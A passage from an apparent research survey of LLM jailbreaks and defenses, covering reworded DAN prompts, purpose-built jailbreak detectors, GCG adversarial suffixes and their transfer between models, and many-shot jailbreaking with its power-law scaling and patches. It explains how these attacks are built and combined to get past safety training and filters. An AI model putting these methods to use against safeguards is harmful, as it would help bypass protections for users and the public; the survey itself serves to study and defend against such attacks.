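The biggest omission in this arithmetic is the 41% of questions that GPT-3.5 answered without a jailbreak. At 38.8%, the average reworded jailbreak still did slightly worse than asking plainly. Much of its recovery may consist of questions that the model had refused only because of the jailbreak around them. The best prompt's ASR was 58.4 points above that of plain questions in June and, after rewording, 44.1 points above in November, about three quarters of the earlier margin. An attacker needs only one good prompt, so the best prompt's result is more worrying than the average.

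Both fractions also use the most successful of six rewordings, chosen after the results were known. With 1% typos, the same calculation gives 29% for the average prompt and 8% for the best. The researchers did not reword the prompts for the June snapshot, so they did not measure how much typos and bad translation weaken an unpatched jailbreak. Errors by a judge that is wrong about one reply in ten could also account for part of an ASR as low as 10.3%. Finally, the fractions don't account for effort. A typical prompt needed seven to ten rewordings, which takes a script a few seconds but could discourage a person typing by hand.

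A developer could run the same test before relying on a patch. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes that when testers find a jailbreak, the developer make several edited variations and give them to different red team members to see whether the patch stops those too. The results would be part of the developer's evidence that its safeguards work.

### A detector trained on one month of jailbreaks

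The November snapshot came nearly eleven months after the first DAN prompt. Developers can update a guard classifier much faster than a model, but the classifier has to recognize jailbreaks, not just harmful subjects. The general-purpose filters of 2023 did this poorly. Shen and colleagues added three of them to the March snapshot, and the best, OpenAI's own moderation service, reduced the average attack success rate by only 9.1 points, from 68.5%.

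In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet and colleagues studied how well a purpose-built detector would have handled the changing jailbreaks of 2023. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December of that year, taking the harmless ones from WildChat, a set of real conversations with a public chatbot. For the detector, they fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts before they reached the chatbot.

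A detector scores each prompt and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks but also flags more harmless prompts, so a miss rate (the share of jailbreaks that get through) means little without the false positive rate (the share of harmless prompts flagged). Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags 9,990 prompts a day, about ten for every jailbreak. At 0.1%, it wrongly flags 999. This is why Piet and colleagues concentrate on very low false positive rates.

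They trained one detector on the first month of data and never updated it. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% in the last month, nine months later. They compared it with detectors retrained weekly, using either human-checked labels or the detector's own predictions. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period.

| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
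|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. The results for the detector trained only once are less certain. Over ten runs with different random seeds, they had a margin of error of about two percentage points, compared with less than a tenth of a point for the retrained detectors.

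Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, even though this might be expected to reinforce a classifier's mistakes. Most new prompts in a given week resembled those of the week before, so the existing detector still labeled them correctly. Retraining on them adjusted the detector slightly toward the newer style, which prepared it for the next week's prompts.

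The method did worse when Piet and colleagues weakened these conditions. With one week of initial training data instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for a detector that started with the same week of data but received human labels. When the self-trained detector also retrained only every two months, it missed 4.5%, the same as a detector that never retrained. Keeping only the half of each week's data that the detector was least certain about raised misses from 0.2% to 2.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, presumably because its own labels are most often wrong in uncertain cases.

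### How far the detector results carry over

The detector trained on a single month of examples and had a miss rate of 5.5% after nine months, but the way the researchers built the data probably makes it look better at generalizing than it is. There is no public record of which jailbreaks people sent to chatbots each day, so Piet and colleagues simulated one. They used 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat to reconstruct the votes for 76 jailbreaks over time, then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, half of the draws favored prompts with the most votes, as a novice might, and half favored prompts whose votes were rising fastest, as an experienced user might. They then gave each drawn jailbreak a different payload.

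This procedure produced 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks, so each of the 76 texts appears about 40 times on average. A prompt that was popular in the first month could reappear in the autumn with a new payload, and the detector could recognize it without generalizing to new jailbreaks. Since JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, the simulated change in later months came largely from shifting votes among existing prompts. The detector probably missed more than 5.5% of jailbreaks whose text it had never seen.

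The other 900 jailbreaks came mostly from the collection used in the three-snapshot test, after a manual check removed about two thirds of the entries. Many of the removed entries were role-play scenes written for a single purpose. The benchmark excludes such prompts, machine-generated text, and conversations that break down a refusal over several turns, so its results apply to human-written, universal jailbreaks that work in one message.

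Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not know about the detector or write prompts to get around it, which is a strong assumption given how quickly DAN's users reworded prompts that stopped working. The rewording test on the November snapshot shows what such users could achieve without inside knowledge. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a similar weakness in detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material a model reads. A simple paraphrasing program could exploit these detectors' reliance on content without access to their inner workings.

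A detector set to a 0.1% false positive rate in the laboratory may have a different rate in use. The developer has to choose the threshold before new traffic arrives, using harmless prompts it already has. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that the same threshold may flag a different share of prompts once the traffic changes, and that curated test prompts can differ a good deal from what real users write.

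### Active monitoring for new kinds of jailbreak

Self-training depends on gradual change, so an entirely new technique could slip past it. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, called active monitoring, that ignores what a prompt looks like and tests what it does. A universal jailbreak should work with many payloads, and active monitoring checks for this property directly:

1. A moderation filter looks for harmful replies from the chatbot, and only the prompts that produced them go further.
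2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from its payload. It did so correctly in 95% of test cases.
3. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category of harm, and sends them to a small chatbot.
4. If the replies cover at least five categories, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

Counting categories rather than harmful replies rules out a common false alarm. A long story written to obtain one kind of content may produce that content ten times, regardless of the new request, but this counts as only one category.

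Active monitoring needs no training data, but it was less accurate than the self-trained detector on the 2023 jailbreaks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies and 18.5% of all attempts, including failed ones. It also can't start until a jailbreak has produced a harmful reply. The researchers accept this delay because they expect any jailbreak worth worrying about to be used again soon.

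Active monitoring's advantage appeared on types of attack absent from the benchmark. The researchers generated jailbreaks with GCG and AutoDAN, which use computer search to produce the text. Among the prompts that obtained harmful replies, active monitoring caught 79% from GCG and 51% from AutoDAN, at a threshold that flags about 1% of harmless prompts. The self-trained detector, which had trained for months on human-written jailbreaks, caught 14% and 10%, though the comparison does not include its false positive rate.

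The two systems can also work together. About 57% of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed had produced harmful replies, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those. Using both raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. Over a longer period, it may be more useful for analysts to review what active monitoring finds and add new techniques to the detector's training data. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a related safeguard, an alarm that goes off when the mix of incoming attacks has changed enough that a detector needs new examples or a new threshold.

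Active monitoring must first use a language model to separate the jailbreak from the request. This step often failed when part of the prompt was nonsense, which explains most of the machine-generated attacks that active monitoring missed.

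## July 2023 onward: Machine-generated adversarial suffixes

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the technique behind the nonsense text that often defeated active monitoring. Until then, most public jailbreaks had come from people trying out wordings by hand, as DAN's users did. Zou and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, had a computer search for an adversarial suffix, a string of about 20 tokens that a user could add to the end of almost any forbidden request. Most of such a string looks like gibberish to a person. The researchers made their suffixes on small open models, and the same strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

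### What the search looks for

A search needs a score to tell it whether one string is better than another. It could use the probability that the model writes a particular harmful answer, but a request has many possible answers, and a string tuned to one of them would be useless for other requests. Zou and colleagues instead scored a string by how likely it made an agreeing first sentence, one that says "Sure" and then repeats the request. The search tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

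loss = −log *p*(agreeing first sentence | request + suffix)

Here *p* is the probability that the model begins its reply with that sentence. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a suffix raised the probability of each of eight tokens from 10% to 90%, the probability of the whole sentence would rise from 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million, to 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

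The score does not depend on the harmful answer itself. Once the model has agreed, it usually goes on to answer. Wei and colleagues had exploited the same weakness with a written instruction. The target sentence repeats the request because a suffix could otherwise score well by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

The search, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would change the score. Calculating them requires the model's weights, so an attacker can run the search on an open model but not directly on ChatGPT. To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues scored it on 25 harmful requests at once, then tested it on 100 new ones. A suffix made on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, worked on 98% of the new requests, and one made on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84%. The best earlier automatic method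 reached 35% on the Llama model.

### Transfer to closed chatbots

To attack commercial models, the researchers made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna and a third using Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model family. They sent these suffixes with 388 new harmful requests to five closed models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each model.

| Model | Request alone | Best of the three suffixes | Ensemble |
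|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% or less | 2.1% |

The ensemble column counts a request as answered if any of four suffixes worked, the fourth being the other three joined together. For PaLM-2, the researchers also drew eight replies to each prompt and counted the request as answered if any reply was harmful, which inflates its figures relative to the others. Still, a single suffix not tuned for these models got answers to about a third or more of the requests on four of the five.

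The joined suffix alone worked on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% of those to GPT-4, which often failed to understand the long input and replied with a request for clarification. One of the researchers then spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them worked.

The suffixes' low success rate against Claude 2 may have more than one cause. Zou and colleagues suspected that Claude's chat interface ran a content filter on each message before the model saw it. They got a harmful answer from Claude 2 by first playing a word game that substituted other words for the key terms, then sending the request with a suffix.

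### What the companies did, by Kolter's account

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publishing and expected the examples in the paper to stop working. Co-author Zico Kolter described what happened next in a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The companies did not explain their changes, so Kolter was describing them from the outside, and he was unsure of parts of his account.

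Kolter believed the companies had responded to the disclosure with little more than a pattern match for the exact string printed in an article about the work. He guessed they added it because so many people were pasting that string into their chatbots.

About two months before the talk, the group's attacks stopped working on ChatGPT. The chatbot would begin to answer, then stop and refuse. Kolter inferred that OpenAI had added a model to check the output, then removed it because it interfered with normal use to stop a tiny number of bad requests. He said he could not confirm this. If he was right, OpenAI gave up the broadest fix, because a check on the answer does not depend on which suffix produced it and can therefore work against suffixes no one has seen before.

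Anthropic had made Claude 2 much harder to attack and then, Kolter said, applied the same hardening to Claude 1. His group could still break Claude with "a little bit of manual engineering". He took this as a sign that the group's automated search was falling short, since a good search should do at least as well as a person.

Kolter also tried a suffix live on ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. He said the chatbot always refused to explain how to hotwire a car, but with the suffix attached it wrote a tutorial on the first try. He had warned the audience that the attack worked about half the time and was harder on GPT-4. The demonstration was a single success, but it came more than four months after the paper was published.

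### Why blocking one string does little

A pattern match for one suffix blocks only that same text, the first of the four steps of patch generalization. Anyone who can run the search can skip to the third step, the same technique in new text, by restarting it from a different random point. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) did this to produce 100 different suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model, though many did not work.

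There are also too many possible strings for any blocklist to cover. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, strings of 20 tokens. No one knows what share of them would work, but even a tiny share could be far more than a company could list. Kolter saw one hopeful sign that the working strings are less varied than this suggests. The random search sometimes produced readable phrases that people had already found by hand, such as one telling the model to write the opposite afterwards. A developer could target such phrases as a group.

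Paraphrases and typos revived many of the blocked role-play prompts of 2023, but earlier research on defenses found that changing a few characters often breaks a suffix. An attacker whose suffix stops working therefore has to make another, which takes computing power. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) allowed up to 24 hours for each search and thought this was beyond an average attacker's means. So filtering out one published suffix is of some use, because it stops people who can only copy and paste.

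Retraining the model on known suffixes would protect it more broadly than a filter. Asked about this after describing the attack, Kolter said that it does little for an open model, because the attacker can run the search again on the retrained version and find a new string. For a closed model, the old suffixes would stop working and the attacker would have no gradients for making new ones. The attacker would need a better substitute model, perhaps an open one trained to imitate the closed one. How much a closed model's secrecy protects it therefore depends on how readily suffixes transfer to it from other models.

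### How widely suffixes transfer

Zou and colleagues' results led many to believe that a suffix made on one model would work on almost any other. Meade and colleagues tested this on 13 open models. They repeated the search with the combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco that had produced the original suffixes, made three suffixes with each combination, and measured how much each suffix raised a model's ASR above that of the plain request. They used a separate model, Llama Guard, to judge whether the replies were harmful. They said the original study had instead looked for stock refusal phrases, a method that can count a useless reply as a success.

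Transfer was inconsistent. The suffixes worked to some extent on a few models but had no average effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B or one version of Starling-7B, another open chatbot. Suffixes made on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not transfer to the 13-billion version, or the other way round. Some models resisted even suffixes made specifically for them. On the 13-billion version of Llama 2, such suffixes raised the ASR by an average of only four points.

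The models that held up best had all gone through preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only on examples of good answers were much weaker. To study the difference, Meade and colleagues trained a base Llama 2 model on answers from the chat version. The copy answered 0.2% of plain harmful requests across five test sets, almost as few as the original, yet the search found working suffixes for it within the first few steps. A model can thus learn to refuse from examples without becoming as robust as the model it copies, and tests with plain requests will not reveal the difference.

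Meade and colleagues did not dispute that the original attack worked, and they reproduced part of it, but their results show how much its success rate depends on a lucky search. They made three suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tried them on 100 new requests, counting successes as the original study did. The best suffix worked on 59.7%, and the average was 38.0%. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for the same model, using one suffix. The higher figures are relevant to risk because an attacker can make several suffixes and keep the best, but they are a poor guide to what a typical search produces.

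On closed models, Meade and colleagues again found that suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 but little to GPT-4. They drew no firm conclusion from this, since OpenAI could have patched either model against suffixes without announcing it.

### Vicuna and the question of similarity

Zou and colleagues offered an explanation for the high rate on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it is partly a copy of the model under attack. In image recognition, attacks transfer much better between a model and its copy than between independent models. If this is why the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5, the rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 may be lower because those models resemble Vicuna less, rather than because their safety training was better. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this by training similar copies of GPT-4 and Claude and seeing whether suffixes made on those copies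 worked better.

Kolter was not convinced that copying was the main cause, because it would not explain why the attacks also worked on other companies' models. He thought it more likely that the models had learned from much the same internet text and so treated the same odd strings as instructions, but he called all of this hypothesis. The attacks' success rates of 66.0% on PaLM-2 and 47.9% on Claude 1 support his objection.

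Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (also titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), came close to running the suggested test. They first compared 20 open models from three families, using 33 kinds of jailbreak, most of them not suffixes. They measured how alike two models were by checking, across 10,000 harmless prompts, whether both models represented the same prompts as similar to one another. Among the most similar pairs, a jailbreak that was strong on one model reliably worked on the other. Among less similar pairs, the results varied, with strong transfer in some.

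They then deliberately made models more alike by training an open model from one family on answers that a model from another family gave to about 52,000 harmless instructions. In one of the three cases, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suffixes made on the open models after this training transferred better to the imitated models than suffixes made on the open models before it.

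This is good evidence that training on ChatGPT's answers could have made Vicuna a better stand-in for GPT-3.5, even if none of those answers were harmful. It does not show how much of the 86.6% came from that training, since Angell and colleagues tested no closed models. It also does not rule out Kolter's explanation, because shared training text can also make two models similar. Shared text could explain the transfer to PaLM-2, while imitation explains the extra success on GPT-3.5.

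An attacker could build such a copy without asking the closed model a forbidden question, so a company that looks for suspicious requests might not notice. Blocking existing suffixes would not prevent the attacker from using the copy to make new ones.

### One mechanism behind many strings

If all suffixes work the same way inside a model, a developer might not have to deal with them one at a time. Two 2025 studies looked for a shared mechanism in small open models.

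Ball and colleagues started from an earlier finding about refusal. If researchers average a model's internal activity over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones, the result is a direction that largely controls whether the model refuses. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. For each prompt, Ball and colleagues measured how strongly the model's activity pointed in this refusal direction, with and without a suffix:

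push = refusal signal without the suffix − refusal signal with the suffix

Across four models, the suffixes that pushed a model's activity furthest away from refusal were the most likely to work on new requests. Requests that produced a weak refusal signal without a suffix were also easier to jailbreak. Suffixes also changed the models' activity in other directions, but these changes mattered less, and their effect varied from model to model. Similarity in meaning between two requests did little to predict whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. Suffixes seem to succeed mainly by weakening a general signal that a request is harmful, whatever the request is about.

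Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, examined how this might happen. A chatbot's software adds a few tokens after each user message to mark where the reply should begin. Before replying, the model draws information from the rest of the prompt into these tokens through a process called attention. The researchers made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each for a single harmful request. Most also worked on some other requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60% of those tested.

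When the researchers cut the flow of attention from the suffix to the final tokens, nearly every successful jailbreak failed. Cutting the flow to other parts of the prompt or the reply had much less effect. Copying the attention output at the final tokens from a successful jailbreak into a failed one made the failed one work in most cases.

In a successful attack, the suffix supplied most of what reached the final tokens in the model's later layers, while the contribution of the harmful request almost disappeared. This fits with the weaker refusal signal that Ball and colleagues measured, since little of the request was left to trigger a refusal. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate more, but the correlation was moderate (0.55), so dominance does not fully explain why some suffixes are universal.

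Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried a fix that needed no examples of suffixes. While the model processed a prompt, they found the 1% of attention links from the user's message to the final tokens that were strongest and cut their strength to a tenth. They tested this on 1,500 prompts with suffixes:

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Share of successful attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 84% |
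| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 61% |

The models' scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two percentage points. The result is the best evidence that one fix can work against many suffixes, including ones the developer has never seen.

However, the fix has not been tested against an attacker who knows about it. The researchers chose the 1,500 prompts in advance, and all their suffixes came from searches on undefended models. An attacker with a copy of the defended model could run the search against the defense as well. Ben-Tov and colleagues showed that a search can take this mechanism into account. When they added attention to the score, the average suffix on Gemma worked on 20.9% of requests instead of 11.2%. Zou and colleagues had pointed to the same problem in image recognition, where attackers eventually defeated every detector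 of this kind by attacking the detector and the model together.

The fix may also not cover other kinds of jailbreak. In the same measurements, hand-written prompts that demanded cooperation dominated the final tokens much less than suffixes did. A persona such as DAN probably works in some other way, so damping attention might not affect it. All of these models are small, and none is a commercial chatbot.

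### How newer models fare

Suffixes from open models now work poorly on the newer commercial models that researchers have tested. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) gave each attack up to 15 tries at each of 100 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any try worked. They turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
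|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| GCG suffixes | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| Suffix with a prompt template ("Adaptive") | 100% | 9% | 44% |

On Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, ordinary suffixes did slightly worse than asking plainly. On GPT-4o, they about doubled the success rate, from a low base. But the Adaptive method, a modified form of the technique that adds a prompt template to the suffix, still got Claude Sonnet 4 to answer 44% of the requests.

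A patch for one jailbreak technique may do little against another. OpenAI had evidently made GPT-3.5 refuse AIM, the role-play prompt that had worked on every question in March 2023. In this test, AIM succeeded on only 2% of requests to GPT-3.5, with five tries each, but machine-generated suffixes succeeded on 99%.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found a similar barrier in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They hid machine-generated text in emails and files read by AI agents to make the agents follow an attacker's instructions. GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but text generated using such models did not transfer to GPT-5. In another method, a language model writes and revises readable instructions using only the target's replies, without gradients. This method succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B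 and about 5% against GPT-5. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

A model that resists transferred suffixes may still be vulnerable to others. Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted every suffix that Meade and colleagues transferred from Vicuna and Guanaco, yet a search on the model itself found one that worked on more than half of new requests. Outsiders cannot run that search on GPT-5 or Claude because the companies do not release the weights. Some of the newer models' apparent resistance may therefore come from keeping the weights secret, and only the companies can find out how much.

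## April 2024 onward: Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking takes only a long prompt, while finding an adversarial suffix takes a computer search and access to some model's weights. The attacker writes a fake conversation in which an AI assistant answers one forbidden question after another, then puts the real request at the end. A chatbot still refuses after a handful of these examples, or shots, but after hundreds it often continues the pattern and answers.

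Anthropic made the attack public in *Many-shot jailbreaking*, an announcement dated April 2, 2024. In the full study, which has the same title, Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the attack on models from four companies.

### Room for hundreds of examples

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models had windows of a million tokens or more. Researchers already knew of short versions of the attack, but these did little against a well-trained chatbot. The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues sent to Claude 2.0 held 256 examples in nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 270 tokens per example. A 4,000-token window would have held about 15 such examples.

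The attack worked less than 10% of the time with up to 32 examples, according to Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier*. With 256 examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to about 75% of requests involving deception, nearly 70% of those involving discrimination, 55% of those about regulated subjects such as drugs and gambling, and 40% of those for violent or hateful material. The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts.

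Another part of the team repeated the test with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing attacks. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best other method HarmBench's developers had tried on that model reached 2%.

The examples did not have to match the harmful request if they were varied enough. Examples about discrimination alone failed to get Claude's help with deception, but a mixture from every other category worked as well as examples of deception. Anil and colleagues therefore thought that one long and varied prompt could serve as a universal jailbreak. The basic attack requires access to the API, because ChatGPT and Claude's own website do not let users insert invented turns into a conversation.

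### The power law

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Given a list of English words with their French translations, for example, a model will translate the next word on the list. Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking was in-context learning from harmful examples, so they measured how both grow with the number of examples.

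Counting successful jailbreaks would not have worked for short prompts, where the count is close to zero. They instead used a loss like the one in the suffix search, the negative logarithm of the probability of a particular harmful answer, which registers changes long before the model ever produces that answer. Averaged over many requests, the loss followed a power law:

loss = *C* / *n*ᵅ + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples. *C*, the intercept, sets how unlikely the harmful answer is before examples have built up, and the exponent α sets how quickly further examples make it more likely. *K* is a floor that the loss approaches. When *K* is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where *C* sets the line's height and α sets its steepness.

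Suppose *K* is 0, α is 0.5, *C* is 20, and the harmful answer is a single word. With 100 examples the loss is 20 / √100 = 2, so the probability of that answer is e⁻², or about 14%. The developer then trains the model until *C* doubles to 40. The same 100 examples now give a loss of 4 and a probability of about 2%, so the patch seems to work. But with 400 examples the loss is 40 / √400 = 2 again. The attacker can therefore undo the patch by using four times as many examples, which fit in a context window four times as long.

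The result depends strongly on the exponent α. Doubling *C* multiplies the number of examples needed by 2 to the power 1/α, which is 16 when α is 0.25 but only 2 when α is 1. Context windows also grew 250-fold, from 4,000 tokens to a million. With an exponent of 0.5, training would have had to raise *C* almost 16-fold (√250 ≈ 15.8) to keep a prompt that filled the window from becoming more effective.

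A developer would do better to push α toward zero, so that extra examples have no effect, or to raise *K*. With a *K* of 7, the probability in this illustration would stay below 0.1% however many examples the prompt contained.

Anil and colleagues found power laws of the same form on ordinary tasks, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. They also showed mathematically that a simplified model that averages information across its examples would produce such a law, but they did not check whether real models work this way. The shared form suggests, but does not prove, that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary learning from examples rely on the same mechanism. If they do, a patch that stops a model from learning bad behavior from examples may also make it worse at learning legitimate tasks from them.

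Larger models are often better at in-context learning. In the Claude 2.0 family, the larger models had larger exponents and took fewer examples to jailbreak. By the arithmetic above, a higher intercept would also protect them less.

### What training did to the curve

Anil and colleagues tracked the intercept and the exponent during a model's normal supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept but did not lower the exponent.

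Anthropic then trained models on the attack itself. In one experiment, it fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to many-shot prompts of up to ten examples and tested it on prompts of up to 30. In another, it included many-shot prompts in the reinforcement learning of a smaller Claude 2.0 model and penalized harmful replies. The intercept rose again and the exponent stayed about the same. The models were less likely to give harmful replies by default, but adding harmful examples to the prompt still raised that likelihood at about the same rate. Anthropic concluded that this kind of fix "merely delayed the jailbreak".

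Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a delay could be enough for a model with a short context window. But an attacker can shorten the prompt needed by adding a second jailbreak. When Anil and colleagues added the instruction to open with an agreeable phrase, which Wei and colleagues had tested, the attack became stronger at every prompt length. In the illustration above, a second jailbreak that halved *C* would undo the training completely. A machine-generated suffix helped a great deal when there were no examples but much less in long prompts, perhaps because the researchers had not tuned it for those positions.

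Filtering for the usual conversation layout would not work for long either. Anil and colleagues tried swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". The slope of the curve barely changed, and the unfamiliar labels seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had not included them.

### Changing the prompt

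Shortening the context window would end the attack, but users want long context windows. Anthropic had more success with methods that classify and modify a prompt before the model receives it. In one case, one of these methods cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

In the study, the 2% success rate came from modifying the prompt alone, in a test where prompts contained 205 examples. The researchers added a warning before the user's prompt, telling Claude that the question might be a trick, and a short reminder after it to answer only if doing so fit its principles. A different defense, putting 20 examples of refusals at the start of the prompt, lowered the success rate only to 54%. The researchers did not measure how the warnings affected ordinary requests, and they tested them on prompts that were not designed to counter a warning.

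The position of the added text may explain much of the difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added just one example, a harmful question followed by a refusal, and varied where they put it. These are their results on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model:

| Position of the refusal example | ASR |
|---|---|
| No example added | 63.5% |
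| Start of the prompt | 58.0% |
| Among the attacker's examples | 42.5% |
| After the user's request | 4.2% |

They also looked at the model's internal activity. After one harmful example, the model represented a harmful request much like other harmful requests. As examples were added, the representation moved steadily toward those of harmless requests, and by 16 examples it lay among them. This resembles the weakened refusal signal that Ball and colleagues found with suffixes. Chen and colleagues argue that the examples act like a brief round of fine-tuning on harmful data, and that a refusal at the end counteracts this effect. Their derivation relies on approximations.

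The added example hardly changed how the model handled harmless requests. On one test of excessive caution, its rate of wrongful refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. But all the attacks tested predate the defense, so the study did not show what an attacker could do after learning that every prompt ends with a refusal.

### A patch that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) disputed the finding that training moves only the intercept in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Nina Panickssery had also worked on the original study. The pair combined two measures on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the same 8-billion-parameter model.

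The first defense was input cleaning. Chatbot software uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and a company that hosts a model can strip these markers from users' messages, so the attacker has to invent imitations. The second defense was fine-tuning on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply, half with real markers and half with imitations. The rest were ordinary conversations and number-pattern puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

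The table shows the share of replies that two judge models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, rated inappropriate at the longest prompts tested. Those prompts had 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of questions. Where their figures differed, the table gives a range.

| Test set | Original model | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
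| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |
| Insults to the user | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |

Sets 2 and 3 came from sources that the training data did not include, so the patch carried over to new questions. With both measures in place, the loss curve for insults no longer fell as examples were added, and the curves for sets 2 and 3 were flat or rose slightly.

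Set 1 was the exception. On Ackerman and Panickssery's logarithmic scale, the patched model's curve started 0.10 above the level at which jailbreaks began and fell by about 0.013 with each doubling of the number of examples, so it would reach that level after nearly eight doublings. They estimated that the attack would start to work at around 256 (2⁸) examples, or about 32,000 tokens.

They considered the projected failure out of reach because they gave the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. Other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. If that is the true limit, the failure would occur well within it, and the patch is another delay for this set of questions, though a longer one.

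Ackerman and Panickssery credit their result to the imitation markers in the training data. They write that without these markers, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. They also suspect that a small model has trouble reading unfamiliar markers, which would make input cleaning look more effective than it would on a larger model.

Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on up to 48. The second study therefore shows that training can flatten the curve on a small model, over the lengths used in training. It is still unknown whether the curve stays flat at several times those lengths or on a model as large as Claude. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope could change in longer prompts, and suggest that training on longer attacks might be enough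 to prevent this.

The side effects were modest. The patched model learned a new pattern from examples as well as the original did and wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. But in long, friendly conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one.

### Which features of a long prompt matter

Both training experiments taught models to resist harmful examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the examples need to be harmful. They sent prompts of up to 128,000 tokens to open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, changing one feature at a time, and counted how many of 50 clearly harmful requests each model answered.

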